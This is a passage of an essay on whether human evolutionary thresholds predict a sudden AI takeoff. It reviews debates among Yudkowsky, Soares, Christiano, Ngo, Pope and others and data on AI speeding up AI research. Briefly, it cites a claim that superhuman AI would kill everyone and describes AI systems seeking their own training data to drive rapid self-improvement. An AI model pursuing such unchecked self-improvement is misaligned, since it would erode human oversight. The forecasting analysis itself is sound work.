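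A population could get past this difficulty if its members were already good at learning alone, because they then produced knowledge worth copying. Knowledge also had to bring enough benefit in their environment to offset the demands of a large brain. Finally, knowledgeable individuals had to have only slightly more offspring than others. When they had far more, selection favoured large-brained individuals who learned alone, and the tendency to copy others disappeared before there was much knowledge to copy.

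In this model, knowledge, brain size and group size drive one another up past the critical point, so brain growth is partly a result of crossing it. The faster growth that began about 2 million years ago would fit the model, but the clear rise in the complexity of stone tools came more than a million years later. Either the early knowledge left little trace in stone, or something else, such as a better diet, started the growth.

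The 85 percent figure is not an estimate for any real species. Muthukrishna and colleagues fixed copying accuracy in each run instead of letting it evolve, and they admit that some of their settings may never occur in nature. They also deliberately put copiers at a disadvantage, which may have made the threshold look higher than it is.

### Learning how to learn

The ability to copy may itself be learned. In *The Cultural Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, Birch and Heyes (2020) propose that culture gradually built the mental skills that make fast cultural change possible.

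A useful technique can spread slowly, when parents who know it have more surviving children and pass it on to them. This may be happening among dolphins in Shark Bay, Western Australia. Some of them wear sponges on their beaks to probe the sea floor for food. Daughters learn this from their mothers, and there is evidence that mothers who use sponges have more offspring. A technique can also spread quickly, when others want to learn it, whether or not it helps anyone have children. An improvement can then reach a whole population within a generation.

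Birch and Heyes think the slow process produced the fast one in stages. Children first picked up habits of attention by watching whom their parents watched. From about 700,000 years ago, they also learned explicit rules, such as learning toolmaking from whoever makes the most symmetrical tools. With rules like these, learners could find experts and copy them closely, so small improvements survived. Finally, groups got better at imitation. A child can learn to imitate by seeing adults copy its movements, or by watching its own reflection. Groups with better imitators would have had better skills and so attracted newcomers, who then learned to imitate well too.

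In this account, genes provided larger brains, longer childhoods and better working memory, but no special mechanism for imitation or for understanding other minds. Birch and Heyes do not think fast cultural change took off at a single moment.

Their idea makes *f* in the simple model depend on *K*. Suppose that a population with almost no knowledge keeps 90 percent of it, and that this share rises by 0.2 percentage points for each additional *c* of knowledge, up to a maximum of 99 percent. Ignoring *g*, the tipping point is at about 36*c*. A population that starts with 30*c* will slowly fall back to about 14*c*, while one that starts with 40*c* will climb to 100*c*. The two populations could have identical genes and differ only because one of them once had a run of good luck or a few exceptional teachers. In that case, comparing their genes would not reveal the threshold.

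The proposal depends on evidence that children today acquire imitation and an understanding of other minds mainly by learning. It would be harder to apply to language, since deaf children in Nicaragua created a grammar that no adult had taught them. It also still relies on genes to explain part of the threshold. Explicit rules require a kind of deliberate thinking that other apes may lack, and Birch and Heyes attribute this thinking to genetic improvements in general abilities.

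### Language as a single step

Language could raise both *f* and *g*, because people who can talk can explain what they know and solve problems together. The question is whether language appeared all at once. In *Why Only Us* (2016), Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky argue that human grammar rests on one operation, Merge, which joins two items into a unit that can itself be joined to another item. For example, a speaker can join "read" to "books", join the result to "will", and continue for as long as memory allows.

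Berwick and Chomsky argue that there is no halfway version of Merge. Either the operation can apply to its own results, so that sentences have no maximum length, or it can't. They infer that Merge arose in a single step, through a small change in the brain's wiring, between roughly 200,000 and 60,000 years ago. In their view, it was used first for thinking and later for communication.

In 1990, Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom argued that grammar is a complex adaptation like the eye, and that natural selection built it gradually, through many steps that were each useful. Someone who can say "lion behind tree" has an advantage over someone who can say only "lion", even if neither can put one clause inside another.

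The argument that Merge is all or nothing is stronger for an abstract rule than for a speaker with limited memory. Imagine a language with 100 nouns and a single way of linking them, as in "the roof of the house". A speaker who can't link nouns has 100 phrases. One who can link them once has another 10,000, and one who can link them twice has another million. If memory improved slowly and occasionally made room for one more link, the number of possible messages would grow about a hundredfold each time, without any new operation. The step from no links to one would still need an explanation, but that step would not have to produce modern language at once.

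Genetics also makes a single late step unlikely, because the ancestors of southern Africans had separated from other populations before the period Berwick and Chomsky propose. In 2020, Bart de Boer and colleagues calculated that a mutation with a huge advantage would probably spread if it arose, but that such mutations are very unlikely to arise. They found that a moderate number of mutations with moderate effects was more likely. This rules out a single mutation as the most likely explanation for Merge, but it doesn't rule out Merge as a description of grammar.

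### Universality

Computers have a threshold of generality. A simple calculator can do only the sums its designers built in, but a universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. Adding memory makes it more practical without changing what it can compute in principle. Some people think minds have a similar threshold. The physicist David Deutsch argues that humans are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* discusses a version of this idea from Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, in which a "General Intelligence Theorem" states that a human-level mind can think about anything thinkable.

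Yudkowsky objects that being able to carry out any computation isn't the same as understanding it. With endless time and paper, someone who cannot grasp linear algebra could simulate John von Neumann's brain by hand and still not understand linear algebra, even though the simulated von Neumann would. If the ability to carry out any computation makes a mind universal, even an immortal mouse would count. The threshold therefore does not explain why humans achieve more than mice in the time they have.

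The best evidence for universality is that people seem able to understand every future technology they can imagine. Yudkowsky doesn't consider this strong evidence, because people can hardly list the technologies they can't imagine. The list would look complete whether or not human understanding had limits. He prefers to say that humans have "significantly more generally applicable intelligence" than chimpanzees, which is a difference of degree.

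### Gains that happen only once

Yudkowsky finds the argument for a communication threshold much stronger. Humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and can share what they learn. The more of human success we attribute to these advantages, the less we can attribute to better individual brains. If learning to accumulate knowledge was the decisive step, it could happen only once, and further improvements to the brain might bring much smaller gains.

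He replies that communication may not be separable from intelligence, since chimpanzees that could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still never understand linear algebra. He adds that humans may have barely crossed the threshold. Speech is a slow and inaccurate way to pass on a skill, and people who could transfer complete skills to one another would accumulate knowledge far better.

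The first step could still have been the most valuable. Yudkowsky imagines a thousand individuals who accumulate 1 percent of one another's thinking outperforming a hundred million who accumulate none. But a thousand who accumulate all of it might lose to a hundred million who accumulate 1 percent. He also gives a counterexample, which is that the printing press seems to have brought larger returns than speech or writing, although it came long after people began to accumulate knowledge.

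The simple model partly supports both sides. With *g* at 0.02, the ceiling disappears when *f* reaches 0.98, and a species can cross that threshold only once. But later improvements can still have large effects. Raising *f* from 0.99 to 1 doubles the growth rate from 1 to 2 percent per generation, which makes the stock nearly 10,000 times as large after 1,000 generations as it would otherwise have been.

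Yudkowsky accepts that hominins crossed real thresholds. He doubts that such a young species is already 99 percent of the way past one of them, and he is extremely sceptical that no large thresholds remain. He concedes that a one-time gain is hard to confirm or refute from growth records alone.

### Telling a critical point from fast growth

To identify a true critical point, researchers would need evidence of a ceiling on knowledge that later disappeared. If a disaster destroyed half of what a population knew, its knowledge would return to the old level and stop there if the population was below the critical point, but would recover and keep growing if it was above. Neither ordinary exponential growth nor the hockey-stick curve that comes from combining items has such a ceiling at any stage.

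Recovery should also get slower near the critical point. In the simple model, the gap between a population's knowledge and its ceiling halves in about 7 generations if *f* + *g* is 0.90, but in 69 generations if it is 0.99. In a population just below the critical point, skills would therefore repeatedly flourish for centuries and then fade. The beads and engravings that appeared and disappeared in Africa before 50,000 years ago look somewhat like this, but changes in climate or gaps in the excavated record could produce the same pattern.

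Luck makes the problem harder, as Winters and Charbonneau (2025) show in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*. They represent a society's technology as one string of zeros and ones and its needs and goals as another. Both strings start with two digits and can get longer, shorter or different. Resources in each generation are

length of needs × match − length of technology × (1 − match),

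where the match runs from 0 to 1. If both strings have 20 digits and a match of 0.75, the society gets 15 − 5 = 10 units, each of which pays for one attempt to change the technology or the needs. At a match of 0.5 it gets nothing and can no longer change.

Winters and Charbonneau ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings. The simulated societies ran out of resources in the vast majority of cases. Growth without limit was extremely rare, and it required technology and needs to adapt to each other, with enough random change to keep both moving. It also depended on what had happened earlier in the run. A society that grew without limit was therefore not necessarily better equipped than one that ran out of resources, and someone who saw only the successful run could not tell whether it was.

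Brain size, group size, language and copying probably all increased at some point in the last 2 million years, and each may have helped the others. Because the takeoff happened only once, we cannot tell which of them mattered most. Neanderthals are a partial second case. Their brains were as large as ours, but they lived in smaller groups and left fewer ornaments, which fits a threshold in population size but also a difference in language or in the accuracy of copying. The peoples who took up farming independently on several continents are better replicates, but they all inherited the same kind of brain, so comparing them can only show what culture does after such a brain has evolved.

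## Does the human case predict a sudden jump in AI?

The human jump in ability happened only once. Some forecasters take it as a reason to expect a similar jump in AI, while others think it had causes that AI development does not share. Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. They mainly disagree about whether takeoff will start suddenly or only after weaker systems have spent some years transforming the economy.

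### The argument for a hidden threshold

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the most recent version of the argument for a sudden start in If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to their 2025 book. Hominin brains got larger and better in small steps, yet humans ended up far more capable than chimpanzees. They argue that if this could happen to brains, it can probably happen to AI. Nobody knows which change in humans was decisive. It might have been communication, a grasp of abstract concepts that gave hominins something worth communicating, or a mixture of abilities that all had to be good enough at once. Developers therefore cannot tell from looking at an AI system how far it is from a similar jump in ability.

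The argument depends on a threshold effect, not a break in the trend, so smooth growth in AI performance would not refute it. This also makes the argument hard to test, because forecasters should expect a steady trend whether or not there is a threshold ahead.

The comparison of sizes is less alarming than it first appears, because a three- or fourfold enlargement is routine for AI. Yudkowsky and Soares note that OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training, while an unofficial estimate for GPT-4 is 1.8 trillion. That is a 1,200-fold increase in about four years. A human brain is 3.3 times the size of a chimpanzee's, and 3.3⁶ is about 1,300, so the increase in AI models was equivalent to roughly six such enlargements. Parameters and cubic centimetres are not equivalent units, so there could still be a threshold ahead.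 Yudkowsky and Soares leave open that the next threshold might require a new type of system and a decade of research.

They also acknowledge that AI may not face the thresholds that humans did. AI systems had some knowledge of language, science and industry from the beginning, so acquiring these may not cause a jump. But AI might lack something hominins always had, such as long-term memory or the ability to keep learning, and improve abruptly once developers add it. The book's main conclusion, that superhuman AI would kill everyone, does not depend on a threshold. They think a threshold would mainly reduce the time people have to react.

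### What selection favoured and what developers want

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the best-known reply in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds". *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as the successor to Robin Hanson, who defended gradual progress in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. Christiano's position is gradual only compared with a sudden jump, since he expects world output to double over some four-year period, growing about 19 percent a year, before it first doubles in a single year. He also puts the probability of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

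Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is usually easier to build and almost as useful. Chimpanzees seem to be a counterexample, since their brains are much like ours but they have almost no technology. His explanation is that natural selection never favoured chimpanzees for inventing technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so they may lack a few simple changes that would have made them far better at these things.

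Suppose a chimpanzee invents a better way to hunt and ten neighbours copy it. The whole group eats better, but the inventor has no advantage over the neighbours, so genes for inventiveness do not spread within the group. Selection also cannot favour a trait because it will help descendants a thousand generations later. If conditions change so that cultural ability helps the individuals who have it, that ability may improve quickly. The record would then show a jump even if intelligence itself has no threshold.

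AI developers, by contrast, want useful systems at every stage. An AI with a chimpanzee's general ability would be very unlike a chimpanzee, because its developers would have directed that ability towards useful work. If some form of generality made systems far more useful, developers would accept slower or more expensive systems to get it early.

The fossils fit part of this account. Brain growth sped up about twelvefold around 2 million years ago in *Homo* but not in *Paranthropus*, so the balance of benefits and costs probably changed in one lineage. We can't tell from skulls whether culture had become more useful or food easier to get. Parents who teach their children can have more surviving descendants, and the children benefit immediately from what they learn, so Christiano goes too far in saying that individuals barely benefit from passing on knowledge.

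### Ngo's two questions

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo splits Christiano's argument into two questions. The first is whether there are simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and he puts the probability at 50 percent. The second is whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement to AI, and he puts that at 30 percent. If the two were independent, the chance that both are true would be 15 percent. Ngo still moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because the questions are hard to define and cover a small part of the evidence.

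He considers three reasons why other animals lack advanced culture and estimates how likely each is to be the most important. The last column shows what each reason would imply for AI.

| Main reason | Probability | Implication for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is of little use without near-human general and social skills | 40% | Usefulness could rise abruptly |
| Selection did not directly favour cultural skills | 45% | The jump may be peculiar to evolution |
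| Cultural skills are too complex to evolve without near-human general and social skills | 15% | New skills could come quickly once others are in place |

Ngo supports the 40 percent estimate with the work on copying accuracy. If each generation has a 90 percent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts ten generations on average, and at 95 percent it lasts twenty. The model by Muthukrishna and colleagues also supports the estimate, since in it copying had to be almost perfect before cumulative culture could evolve among animals that learned alone.

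There may have been little selection for cultural skills because culture requires more than one individual. Language is useless without a listener, and listeners have to trust the speaker. But Ngo notes that many altruistic behaviours have overcome similar obstacles, for example by starting among relatives, so it is puzzling that simple culture did not. He still considers this explanation the most likely, because he can imagine breeders producing chimpanzees with useful cultural skills within a few thousand years.

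Developers may overlook simple improvements too. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a critique of early neural networks, most AI researchers dismissed the approach that led to today's systems. Such delays matter more if the missing idea becomes more valuable as computing power grows. Suppose performance grows with the square root of computing power, and a new idea would make it grow in direct proportion. With 100 units of computing power, the idea raises performance tenfold, from 10 to 100. If researchers find it only when they have 10,000 units, it raises performance a hundredfold, from 100 to 10,000. Ngo thinks AI research may increasingly work this way.

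Developers who want usefulness also cannot always train for it directly. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, which is easy to measure, and hoped that broader abilities would follow. This is close to the human case, where the ability to do physics was a side effect of selection for something else. Christiano answers that the field as a whole still selects for usefulness, even if a single training run does not, because developers can test a model on real work and change their methods if it performs badly. People can also fill the gaps in an AI's abilities, as Ngo admits, so a system can be useful before it is good at everything, whereas an animal has no such help and must be competent all round to survive.

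In the discussion that followed, Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, defended Christiano with an analogy. A physicist who takes up abstract algebra for a research project learns it quickly after years of mathematical practice. A graph of the physicist's skill in algebra would show a jump, but not learning it sooner was not an oversight, because the physicist was trying to learn physics. Ngo replied that culture eventually helped people reproduce much more, so it is equally fair to say that evolution missed an opportunity.

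Shah and Ngo did disagree about a thought experiment in which people breed monkeys for many generations, always choosing those that seem to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected the monkeys' progress to be much more gradual than that of humans, while Ngo leaned slightly towards a similar jump. Nobody can run this experiment. But some participants pointed out that even if Shah is right about the monkeys, simple changes that greatly improve a chimpanzee's culture would suggest that simple changes might also greatly improve an AI.

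### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the question in an online chat, after Yudkowsky went through "Takeoff speeds" passage by passage. Yudkowsky mainly argues that the human case shows which kinds of mind are possible, whatever selection happened to favour. The brain that evolved for chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals could also design a nuclear plant. This takes chemistry, metallurgy and other fields that no early hominin encountered, so people cannot have a separate adaptation for each. Evolution works by adding a fairly small number of genes. He infers that a modest change to an ape's brain can improve a vast range of abilities together, and that AI developers could come across a similar change.

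He accuses Christiano of an argument from ignorance. In his view, Christiano shows only that AI development differs from evolution, then assumes smooth progress by default without explaining why the difference would produce it. But he accepts that generality should develop somewhat differently if developers aim for it. GPT-3 and the game-playing system MuZero were already broad in a shallow way, because they could learn simple patterns from far more data than any animal can.

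Yudkowsky also thinks developers could exploit a new general ability much faster than hominins did, by running a working design on a hundred times as much hardware and making some of its thinking 10,000 times as fast. A system might therefore be weaker than a human when it first became general, as Christiano expects, and still improve very quickly afterwards.

Yudkowsky rejects the idea that nearly finished technology has nearly the same effect as finished technology. He says chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the brain technology "but not 10% of the environmental impact". But for most of human history, impact was a poor measure of the brain. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and has farmed for about 12,000, or 4 percent of that time. For most of the time before farming, people with brains of modern size also had far less than 10 percent of today's impact. A large part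 of the jump in impact must have come from culture and population, not from a late change in the brain. This weakens Yudkowsky's inference about brain design, but it also shows that an ability can exist for a long time before it has large effects, so anyone waiting for economic effects might notice the ability late.

The genetic evidence doesn't much support a small design change either, because it points to many changes over millions of years. A change can be modest compared with the complexity of a brain and still be far too large to happen in one step.

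### When the faster process takes over

Christiano expects AI to take over its own development gradually. At some point AI will make the whole field progress twice as fast, and the next doubling might come after six months and the one after that in three. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one half as long, the intervals add up to

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months.

His scenario therefore also becomes extremely fast by the end. But AI would overtake human researchers when the two were about equally productive, which would give people some warning. He compares this to culture, which he thinks overtook biological evolution when the two were about equally fast, not when culture was already infinitely faster.

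Yudkowsky asked when in hominin history intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution. Nobody can give a date, because the two speeds have no common unit, but intelligence seems to have overtaken evolution over hundreds of thousands of years. Stone tools became clearly more complex from about 600,000 years ago, when brains were still growing, and innovation kept speeding up after brains had reached their modern size. Such a long transition supports Christiano's view, although it took less than a tenth of the time since the split from chimpanzees.

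How sudden the human case looks depends on the period chosen for comparison, and biology gives no basis for choosing one. Yudkowsky says that people went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to barely able to build AI in about 10,000 years, a very short time in evolution. He translates this into a month or even an hour of AI development. But 10,000 years is 0.14 percent of the seven million years of hominin history, and 3.3 percent of the history of *Homo sapiens*. The same shares of a ten-year AI project would be about five days and four months.

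### Learning that used to die with each individual

In 2023, the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that the human jump had a specific cause that AI training lacks. Animals learn throughout their lives, but what they have learned disappears when they die. The next generation inherits only genes, which change slightly each time. Pope illustrated the waste with a rough calculation. If a brain makes two small adjustments per second for 20 years, it makes

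2 × 86,400 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion adjustments,

compared with one round of natural selection. If culture saves even one ten-thousandth of this learning, it adds information about 100,000 times as fast as evolution does. On this account, individual brains improved smoothly, and human power jumped when culture released an enormous reserve of learning.

The calculation treats one adjustment in one brain as equal to one generation of selection on a whole population, and the share that culture saves is a guess. But even if the result were a thousand times too high, culture would still be about a hundred times as fast as evolution.

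Pope sees no such reserve in AI. Developers use most of their computing power to train a few large models, rather than searching slowly over millions of designs and deleting each one after it has learned from scratch. Researchers have tried two-level methods, in which an outer process adjusts how an inner one learns. One method used 10 to 40 times as much computing power on the inner level as on the outer, far short of the factor of a billion. Later researchers got about the same performance with almost none of the inner part.

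Each new model does usually start from scratch, which looks like the death of a generation. But new models also use far more computing power than old ones. If each uses ten times as much as the last, all its predecessors together used

1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + … = 1/9

of what it uses, or about 11 percent. Saving all their learning would help, but it would not produce a jump on the human scale.

Pope compares forecasting AI from human evolution to judging car safety by a company that uses landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but that is no evidence that other companies' cars will. He does not rule out a fast takeoff, since AI systems could speed up AI research or seek out their own training data, and either could start a feedback loop. He expects such loops to be less abrupt than the rise of human culture, because neither would suddenly release a process many orders of magnitude faster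 than the one before it.

### Animals that pass on what they learn

Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, replied that Pope's account of evolution is speculative at best. Animals have many ways to influence the next generation besides genes. Parents teach, the young imitate, mothers pass on hormones and microbes, and beavers leave dams behind. Some monkey brain regions have mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey makes a movement and when it sees another make it. Kulveit regards these as a channel for copying behaviour and finds it suspicious that such a valuable opportunity would have gone unused for so long. Mirror neurons are fairly weak evidence, though, since recognising a familiar movement differs from learning a new one.

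Kulveit suggests that hominins may have lacked a discovery rather than the capacity to transmit one. In his toy example, an ancestor who repeats one exact sequence of 128 zeros and ones gains a magic spell that increases reproductive success by half. Any brain could store and pass on a sequence that short, but there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible ones. Nothing would happen until someone found the right sequence, and then the advantage would appear at once. Symbolic language might have been such a discovery, though Kulveit does not claim that it was. He argues that nobody understands the human jump well enough to say that its cause is missing from AI.

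The simple model of knowledge reconciles much of what Pope and Kulveit say. A population that keeps 90 percent of its knowledge passes on a great deal but still reaches a ceiling. So the fact that some animals have traditions but no takeoff refutes the claim that all learning dies with the individual. It does not refute the claim that hominins crossed a critical level of transmission. Pope also has to show that AI is not below a critical level of its own.

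Kulveit thinks AI learning is obviously wasteful. In 2023, if a user explained something new to GPT-4, the model didn't retain it in the next conversation. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that memory and continuous learning are important gaps, what thousands of copies learn and lose could be a reserve like the one Pope describes in animals. Developers could draw on it gradually by training each new model on records of what earlier ones did. A sudden gain would be more likely if they found a way for one system to learn continuously from all its copies.

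### Does an explained jump still count as evidence?

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz grants some of Pope's distinctions but rejects the conclusion that human evolution provides no evidence. He argues that if understanding an event's cause made the event irrelevant to anything with a different cause, forecasters would have to discard almost every historical comparison. He also argues that if civilisation had emerged through millions of years of steady gains, people would surely count that as evidence against a sudden jump in AI, so the jump that did happen must count at least a little in favour of one.

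Christiano had already proposed a limit on how much it can count. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone looks at the record, that selection would neglect the relevant abilities and then suddenly favour them. In that case there would be a jump even if intelligence has no threshold. The probability of a jump without a threshold is therefore at least *p*, and the probability with one is at most 1. By Bayes' rule, seeing the jump can multiply the odds of a threshold by no more than

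1 / *p*.

Suppose someone initially gives a threshold a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4. The human jump can raise this to at most 33 percent if *p* is 0.5, and at most 83 percent if *p* is 0.05. Yudkowsky replies that stories designed to explain away awkward evidence often have a low prior probability. Much of their disagreement is about the value of *p*. Fossils and ancient DNA suggest that selection often changes strength and direction, which makes a very small *p* hard to defend. But they do not show how often a change would favour culture.

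Mowshowitz also finds Pope's remaining routes to a fast takeoff very similar to human culture, because an AI that seeks out data to train its successors is doing much the same as people who write textbooks for their children. He points to a long series of ever shorter periods, from hundreds of millions of years for land animals to thousands for farming, centuries for industry and decades for computers. AI that accelerated research for a few years, and then for some months with little human involvement, would continue the series. The series is weaker evidence than it seems, because people divide recent history more finely than the distant past. But the similarity between the feedback loops is still a problem for Pope, who has to explain why the AI version would be milder.

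### One mind or a whole civilisation

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding objects to comparing a single AI with a single human, because a brain on its own accomplishes little. Human power comes from what large numbers of people have learned, built and shared. Vinding identifies two steps that separated humans from chimpanzees: symbolic language and technology that builds on earlier technology. He calls each a "zero-to-one" difference, because a species that has acquired something like science can only improve it from then on. AI could therefore surpass people without repeating the steps that separated humans from apes.

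He also argues that early *Homo sapiens* presumably had roughly the same potential for science as people today, but no culture that could teach it to them. The greatest growth in human power therefore came between early and present-day humans, as many people exchanged ideas over thousands of years. A forecaster who attributes all of that growth to a better brain will expect too much from improving one machine.

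Some of Vinding's supporting evidence is weaker. He says chimpanzees have better working memory than people. In the best-known test, a trained young chimpanzee recalled five flashed numerals better than people who had not practised, but people later matched it after practising. "Zero" is also an exaggeration, since apes have traditions and some have learned to use symbols. Deaf children in Nicaragua created a grammar, which shows that culture alone does not explain the difference between species.

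Vinding uses chess to question the idea that all human minds lie close together on a scale and that AI will soon be far above them. Elo ratings predict who will win a chess game. A beginner might have a rating of about 300, the highest human rating on record is 2,882, and estimates for perfect play are around 3,600. By this measure, the best player is much further from a beginner than from perfect play. Computers needed more than four decades and a million times more computing power to get from beating a novice to beating the world champion in 1997. But chess has an upper limit, and there may be far more room above the best humans in science or engineering. Vinding partly acknowledges this by calling chess only one example.

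The importance of groups doesn't rule out a sudden jump in AI either. Hominins needed thousands of generations to build up a large population and a body of shared knowledge, but developers can run many copies of a model, each starting with much of what people have written. If a new system could use the copies and the knowledge better than its predecessors, it would not have to wait for either to grow. Vinding's argument is therefore stronger against a scenario in which a single machine outgrows the world through its own intelligence than against one in which a large group of AI systems learn from one another.

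### Which premises the biology supports

Each position depends on a claim about human evolution as well as one about AI. The table covers only the claims about evolution.

| Position | What it needs to be true of human evolution | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It | Gradual change in brains produced a sharp rise in ability | Good for gradual change; the sharp rise is clear in culture but unproven in individual minds |
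| Yudkowsky in 2021 | A modest change to an ape brain made it general | Mixed: similar anatomy, but many genetic changes |
| Christiano | Selection began to favour the decisive abilities only late | Plausible; selection changed, but its target is unknown |
| Ngo | Culture may have been useless or out of reach below near-human ability | Some support from models, little direct evidence |
| Pope | Brains improved smoothly, and culture then released learning that had been lost | Partly supported; other animals also save some learning |
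| Kulveit | Animals pass on learning, and the cause of the human jump is uncertain | Good |
| Mowshowitz | The rise in human power was unusually fast | Good for recent millennia |
| Vinding | Most of the growth in power came from culture after modern brains had evolved | Good for farming and science, weaker for language |

Human power grew fastest after brains had stopped growing, so a threshold in accumulated culture has much better support than a threshold inside the individual brain. This favours Pope and Vinding over the simplest reading of Yudkowsky and Soares, in which a somewhat larger and better brain was enough. It doesn't refute the more careful version of their argument, because the brain may have needed to reach a certain level before culture could accumulate quickly.

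Christiano's explanation is compatible with a threshold. Selection for culture may have been weak or absent for millions of years, and culture may also have become self-sustaining only once copying was accurate enough. If both are true, developers who aimed for usefulness from the start would probably reach the threshold sooner and with weaker systems than evolution did, but they could still see a sharp change when they crossed it.

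The human case makes a sudden jump in AI somewhat more credible, but not the default expectation. How much more credible depends mainly on whether AI, like early hominins, still lacks an ability that would let its gains build on one another. Evidence from skulls, genes and stone tools can't settle that, because it depends on how AI systems learn, share what they learn and help build their successors.

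## Has AI progress so far looked like crossing a threshold?

The rival explanations of the jump from apes to humans predict different patterns of AI progress. If apes lack technology only because selection never favoured it, as Christiano argues, then AI should improve without leaps, because developers are always trying to make it more useful. If brains and culture reinforced each other's growth, AI should improve faster and faster as it begins to help with its own development. If hominins crossed a threshold, AI's abilities could change abruptly even while the resources put into it grow smoothly.

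### The length of tasks AI can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known measure of the overall trend. It times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR then fits an S-shaped curve for each system, relating its chance of success on a task to the time people need. The system's time horizon is the human working time at which that chance is 50 percent. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the system runs, and a system with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person.

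The first three rows of the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure in November. The last row is the doubling time for that update, as given in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
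| 2019–2025 | 196 days | × 3.6 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | × 7 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | × 17 |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | × 10 |

Growth has therefore sped up even in percentage terms compared with the long-run trend. The last row comes from a different set of tasks, so it does not show a slowdown. The choice of tasks matters a lot: when METR revised its tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The best model in the January data had a horizon of a little over five hours.

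The pace is better established than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by no more than 10 percent. But if the human times were all too long, or all too short, by the typical difference between people, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

As with brain volume, the choice of scale can create or hide a jump in AI progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how much harder tasks get for AI as they take people longer, and found almost no increase in difficulty between about 2 and 30 minutes. If an AI improved at a constant pace, its time horizon would therefore jump from 3 minutes to 30, then take much longer to increase tenfold again, to 5 hours. The jump would look like a threshold in the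 AI, but it would happen because task difficulty barely rises with length in that range.

### A bend in the curve

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether the pace of AI progress had changed. It took four measures of AI ability and fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to one that becomes infinite on a fixed date, to the early part of each record. It then checked how well each curve predicted the following six months.

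Progress had sped up on three of the four measures (METR's time horizon, a mathematics index, and Epoch's general index of test results). Two straight lines fit the data best, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep. Progress did not change pace on the fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, but this measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

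This is the closest thing to a break in the trend in the aggregate data. Developers had changed their methods, using more reinforcement learning (training by reward) and more computing power for each answer, so it isn't a case of smooth inputs producing a sharp result. It fits Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion that AI may improve abruptly when developers add something it lacked. But several smoothly accelerating curves predicted the data nearly as well, so Epoch can't be sure of the trend's shape, a difficulty that studies of fossil skulls share.

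### AI that speeds up AI research

The strongest evidence of recent acceleration comes from METR staff who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, between August and October 2026. Their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

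The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, but thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

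Doubling the pace takes far more than twice the research effort. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in steps. She is on METR's staff but had no part in the assessment. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. Suppose that each used to supply half of the progress and that computing power keeps growing at its old rate. For total progress to double, methods must then improve three times as fast:

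0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.

Finding better methods takes both research labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, tripling the pace takes nine (3²) times as much labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because the easiest ideas are found first and later ones take more work. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

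These figures show feedback rather than a threshold. If effort rose tenfold and speed only doubled, the return on each unit of effort fell to about a fifth, whereas at a threshold it would have risen. Cotra's calculation partly assumes this result, because its model has diminishing returns built in, and the staff's estimates are the only independent support. Still, METR's finding doesn't require a level of ability above which progress works differently. Better models help people build better models at every level, much as larger brains may have helped hominins get the food needed to support still larger ones.

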